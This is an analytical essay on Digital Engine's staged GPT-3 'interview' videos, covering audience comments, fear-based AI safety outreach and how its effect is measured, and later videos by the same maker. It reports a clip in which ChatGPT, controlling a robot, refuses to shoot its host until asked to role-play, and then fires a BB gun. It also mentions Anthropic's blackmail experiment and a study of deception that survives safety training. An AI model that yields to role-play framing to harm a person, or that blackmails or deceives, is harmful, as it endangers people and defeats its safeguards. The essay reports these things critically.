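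Five other comments attributed the threats to the AI imitating human writing. One viewer suspected that the AI had read Twitter, and another wrote that "our own paranoia is turning into training data". Two of the five suggested remedies. One wanted to remove the angry material from the training text, and the other thought that talking about AI as a companion would lead it to act like one. Tice and colleagues tested similar ideas in an experiment, and their results favour the second remedy.

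The viewer who wanted to remove the angry material compared a language model to a cassette tape. The comparison is wrong because GPT-3 composes new sentences. But the viewer also concluded that the AI wasn't sentient and was "still dangerous", which is a more careful position than the one in the video titles.

One viewer asked how loaded the questions were and in what context the channel had asked them. Another asked whether the AI reacts like this in plain text. The copy includes no answer to either. A third viewer cited the AI's remark about the way it was programmed and inferred that someone had programmed it to react to key words. Nobody wrote such rules for GPT-3, so this viewer had believed the AI's account of itself while trying to debunk it.

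Of the remaining two comments, one mocks people for creating AI in their own image and then worrying about it. The other warns that the time to worry is when an AI decides to fail a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. It is the only comment that gives a plain warning without also explaining the threats.

These comments can't be taken to represent the audience. A video with millions of views normally attracts thousands of comments, and the few in the copy are probably ones that YouTube ranked highly, which would favour jokes. In a comment pinned above them all, the channel states that GPT-3 isn't conscious. At least one viewer mentions ChatGPT, so they must have written after its release on 30 November 2022, by which time many more people had used a chatbot.

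The earlier videos may have caused more alarm. Digital Engine wrote in October that some people had asked whether the AI was real, which it found understandable "as it's a shock", and that it had tried to calm anxiety. This suggests that the September audience had not mostly laughed.

### Reposts, partners and missing critics

The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the videos without assessing them. Its September repost consists of the channel's description, with comments closed. It filed the November video under the categories Elon Musk, robotics and transportation, and its copy of the description omits the channel's reassurance that the AI isn't dangerous. People who found the videos there had less help judging the AI's words than people who read the full descriptions on YouTube.

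No researcher, journalist or fact-checker seems to have published a criticism of the 2022 videos or a check of the chat records. The Guardian's GPT-3 essay, by comparison, drew criticism on the day it appeared. People who write about the media are more likely to challenge a national newspaper's claim that a robot wrote an article than a YouTube channel's claim, so we can't infer from the lack of criticism whether experts would have found the videos fair.

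There is some indirect evidence of how people in AI safety regarded the channel's maker, John Leaver. In its mid-2024 newsletter *New $4 million grants program!*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, calls Leaver's channel Pindex a partner. The institute said it had helped Pindex produce a video in which the actor Stephen Fry explains those risks. So at least one established organisation was willing to work with Leaver after the GPT-3 interviews. But the newsletter doesn't mention the interviews, and a video presented by a well-known actor doesn't raise the same question about who is speaking.

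### Does fear get the message across?

Digital Engine defended its approach under the October video, writing that some experts use frightening videos such as *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones, while others stick to academic discussion "and tend to be ignored". It admitted it was never sure of the right balance.

There is good evidence that fear can attract an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. Spartz took the idea from a detail in Anthropic's paper, presumably the scenario in which models let an executive die, which was more contrived than the blackmail scenario.

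But an established audience and a trusted host can apparently attract many of the viewers that Digital Engine thought required fear. The same article describes ControlAI, a British campaign group whose own channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026. An episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. Hank Green, whose show it is, says he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

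Digital Engine's own figures support this. Its 2021 robot video had a mild title, *AI robots take off with Boston Dynamics*, and did nearly as well as the GPT-3 interviews. An August 2024 video that called an AI project "our greatest extinction risk" has only 298,200 engagements. The older video's three extra years online are unlikely to explain the 25-fold difference.

Even if frightening videos do reach more people, the defence also depends on what those people learn. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a way to take both into account. GiveWell is an organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and the two wanted something similar for AI safety, starting with YouTube. Their formula is

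$$\text{quality-adjusted minutes} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

They then divide the result by the cost of making the videos. $Q_a$ measures the audience and is 1 for an average person and higher for people who have more influence or are at a turning point in their careers. $Q_f$, which they call fidelity, measures how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber, has a $Q_f$ of 1. $Q_m$ measures how closely the message matches the one the scorer most wants to spread, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite message.

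Abramovitch and Chen explain how they gathered data for five channels, which do not include Digital Engine. The formula still helps show what the defence depends on.

The formula gives heavy weight to reach. If another video had 500,000 views and the same length, cost, audience and share watched as the July video, the July video would match its score even if each of its minutes were worth only about an eighteenth as much. By this measure, a popular video that introduces the subject crudely can do more good than a careful one with fewer views.

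However, $Q_m$ can be negative, in which case a larger audience makes the result worse. Suppose the scorer wants viewers to understand that an AI could be dangerous without feeling anything. Some viewers might learn this from the videos, while others might conclude that AI is conscious and hates people for mistreating it. If the first lesson is worth 0.5 and the second −0.5, the average would be 0.1 if 60% of viewers learned the first and 40% the second, and −0.1 if the shares were reversed. Nobody seems to have asked viewers what they believed afterwards, so these numbers are made up, but they show that the success of the videos could depend on the beliefs of a fifth of the audience.

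In the surviving comments, five viewers attributed the AI's threats to human writing. They understood something important about language models, though they may have known it before watching. The five who joked about the AI's grievance had at least noticed it, but it is the part of the speech least relevant to the danger that experts describe.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) criticizes the scoring method, arguing that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Its main example is a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A more polished video from Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi believes it produced far fewer emails.

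The 2022 interviews would do badly by this standard. Their surviving descriptions direct viewers to the sponsor, background reading and the chat records, but contain no request to do anything about AI safety. Abramovitch responds to such objections by arguing that longer viewing is more likely to lead to action than a short clip. Trazzi also accepts that a video might be only the first step towards a years-long career change, and that introducing people to a topic differs in purpose from getting them to act. He suggests comparing videos only with others of the same kind. For Digital Engine, that would mean other introductions for a mass audience, for which large view counts matter more.

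Trazzi had a stake in the argument because Abramovitch and Chen had scored his videos. In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, he said that correcting errors in the data raised the score of his short clips from 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch accepted that some data might be wrong but stood by his estimate of the costs. If two informed people with the same figures can differ twentyfold about these clips, a score for Digital Engine's 2022 videos would mostly reflect the scorer's assumptions.

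The defence also leaves out a third option, which was to keep the frightening speech and show next to it the words from Musk and Ameca that GPT-3 was responding to. The video would have held nearly as much attention and taught viewers how a language model comes to make threats.

### From GPT-3 interviews to armed robots

The channel kept its alarming titles after 2022 but relied more on named experts and published research. The table shows some of the later videos, with engagements from LunarCrush as of February 2026.

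| Published | Title | Engagements | Named in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-5 AI spy shows how it can destroy the US in a day | 1.1 million | GPT-4, Llama 2, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development |
| February 2024 | AI robots transform hospitals and battlefields | 818,800 | Anthropic's study of deceptive behaviour that survives safety training |
| March 2025 | Why experts say AI will spark WW3 | 859,700 | AI researchers Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton |
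| January 2026 | AI robot given deadly power does exactly what experts warned | 674,600 | Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher |

The 2023 video is closest to the old format because its title again has an AI describing an attack. GPT-5 did not exist at the time, so the "GPT-5 AI spy" must have been a fictional character or another model playing one. Viewers could look up the studies and interviews behind many of the claims in later videos, which was impossible with GPT-3's statements about its own anger. The channel also began to ask for action, urging viewers in October and November 2025 to sign a public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

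The interview format continued on Inside AI, which Leaver apparently also runs. Video Highlight's *ChatGPT in a kids robot does exactly what experts warned*, a machine-made summary that includes the original description, lists ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and a "jailbroken" AI (one whose safeguards someone has bypassed). The video puts a chatbot into a Furby, a talking toy, and mixes the AIs' answers with clips of experts.

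Inside AI's best-known video shows a humanoid robot shooting its host with a BB gun. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* reports that ChatGPT controlled the robot, with a human helping to send commands. The article also says that the robot refused to shoot the host, Jason Howell, until he asked it to role-play a robot that wanted to. Some viewers suspected the video was staged because the host and the robot never appear in the same shot, as Buckley notes in *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation*.

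The clip therefore probably came from Leaver's channel, although the news reports don't mention him. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, the list that links him to Inside AI, also says that he often looks for hosts, which would explain Howell's role. The titles also offer some support, since both channels repeatedly use the phrase "what experts warned", which Digital Engine had already used for the GPT-3 anger video in 2022.

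Lam (2025) reported in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* that the clip had more than a million views by 21 December 2025. It received the press attention that the GPT-3 interviews never had. PC Gamer printed the whole exchange, on the grounds that the steps leading a chatbot to such a point always matter. Buckley argued that even a staged clip would show how easily chatbots go off track, but if the channel staged the shooting, the clip isn't evidence of how chatbots behave.

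Still, the clip is more open than the 2022 interviews about what the AI was told. Viewers hear Howell ask for the role play just before the robot fires, so they can judge how much the request explains the shot. Viewers of the September 2022 video had to wait almost a month for Digital Engine to identify the words it had given GPT-3.
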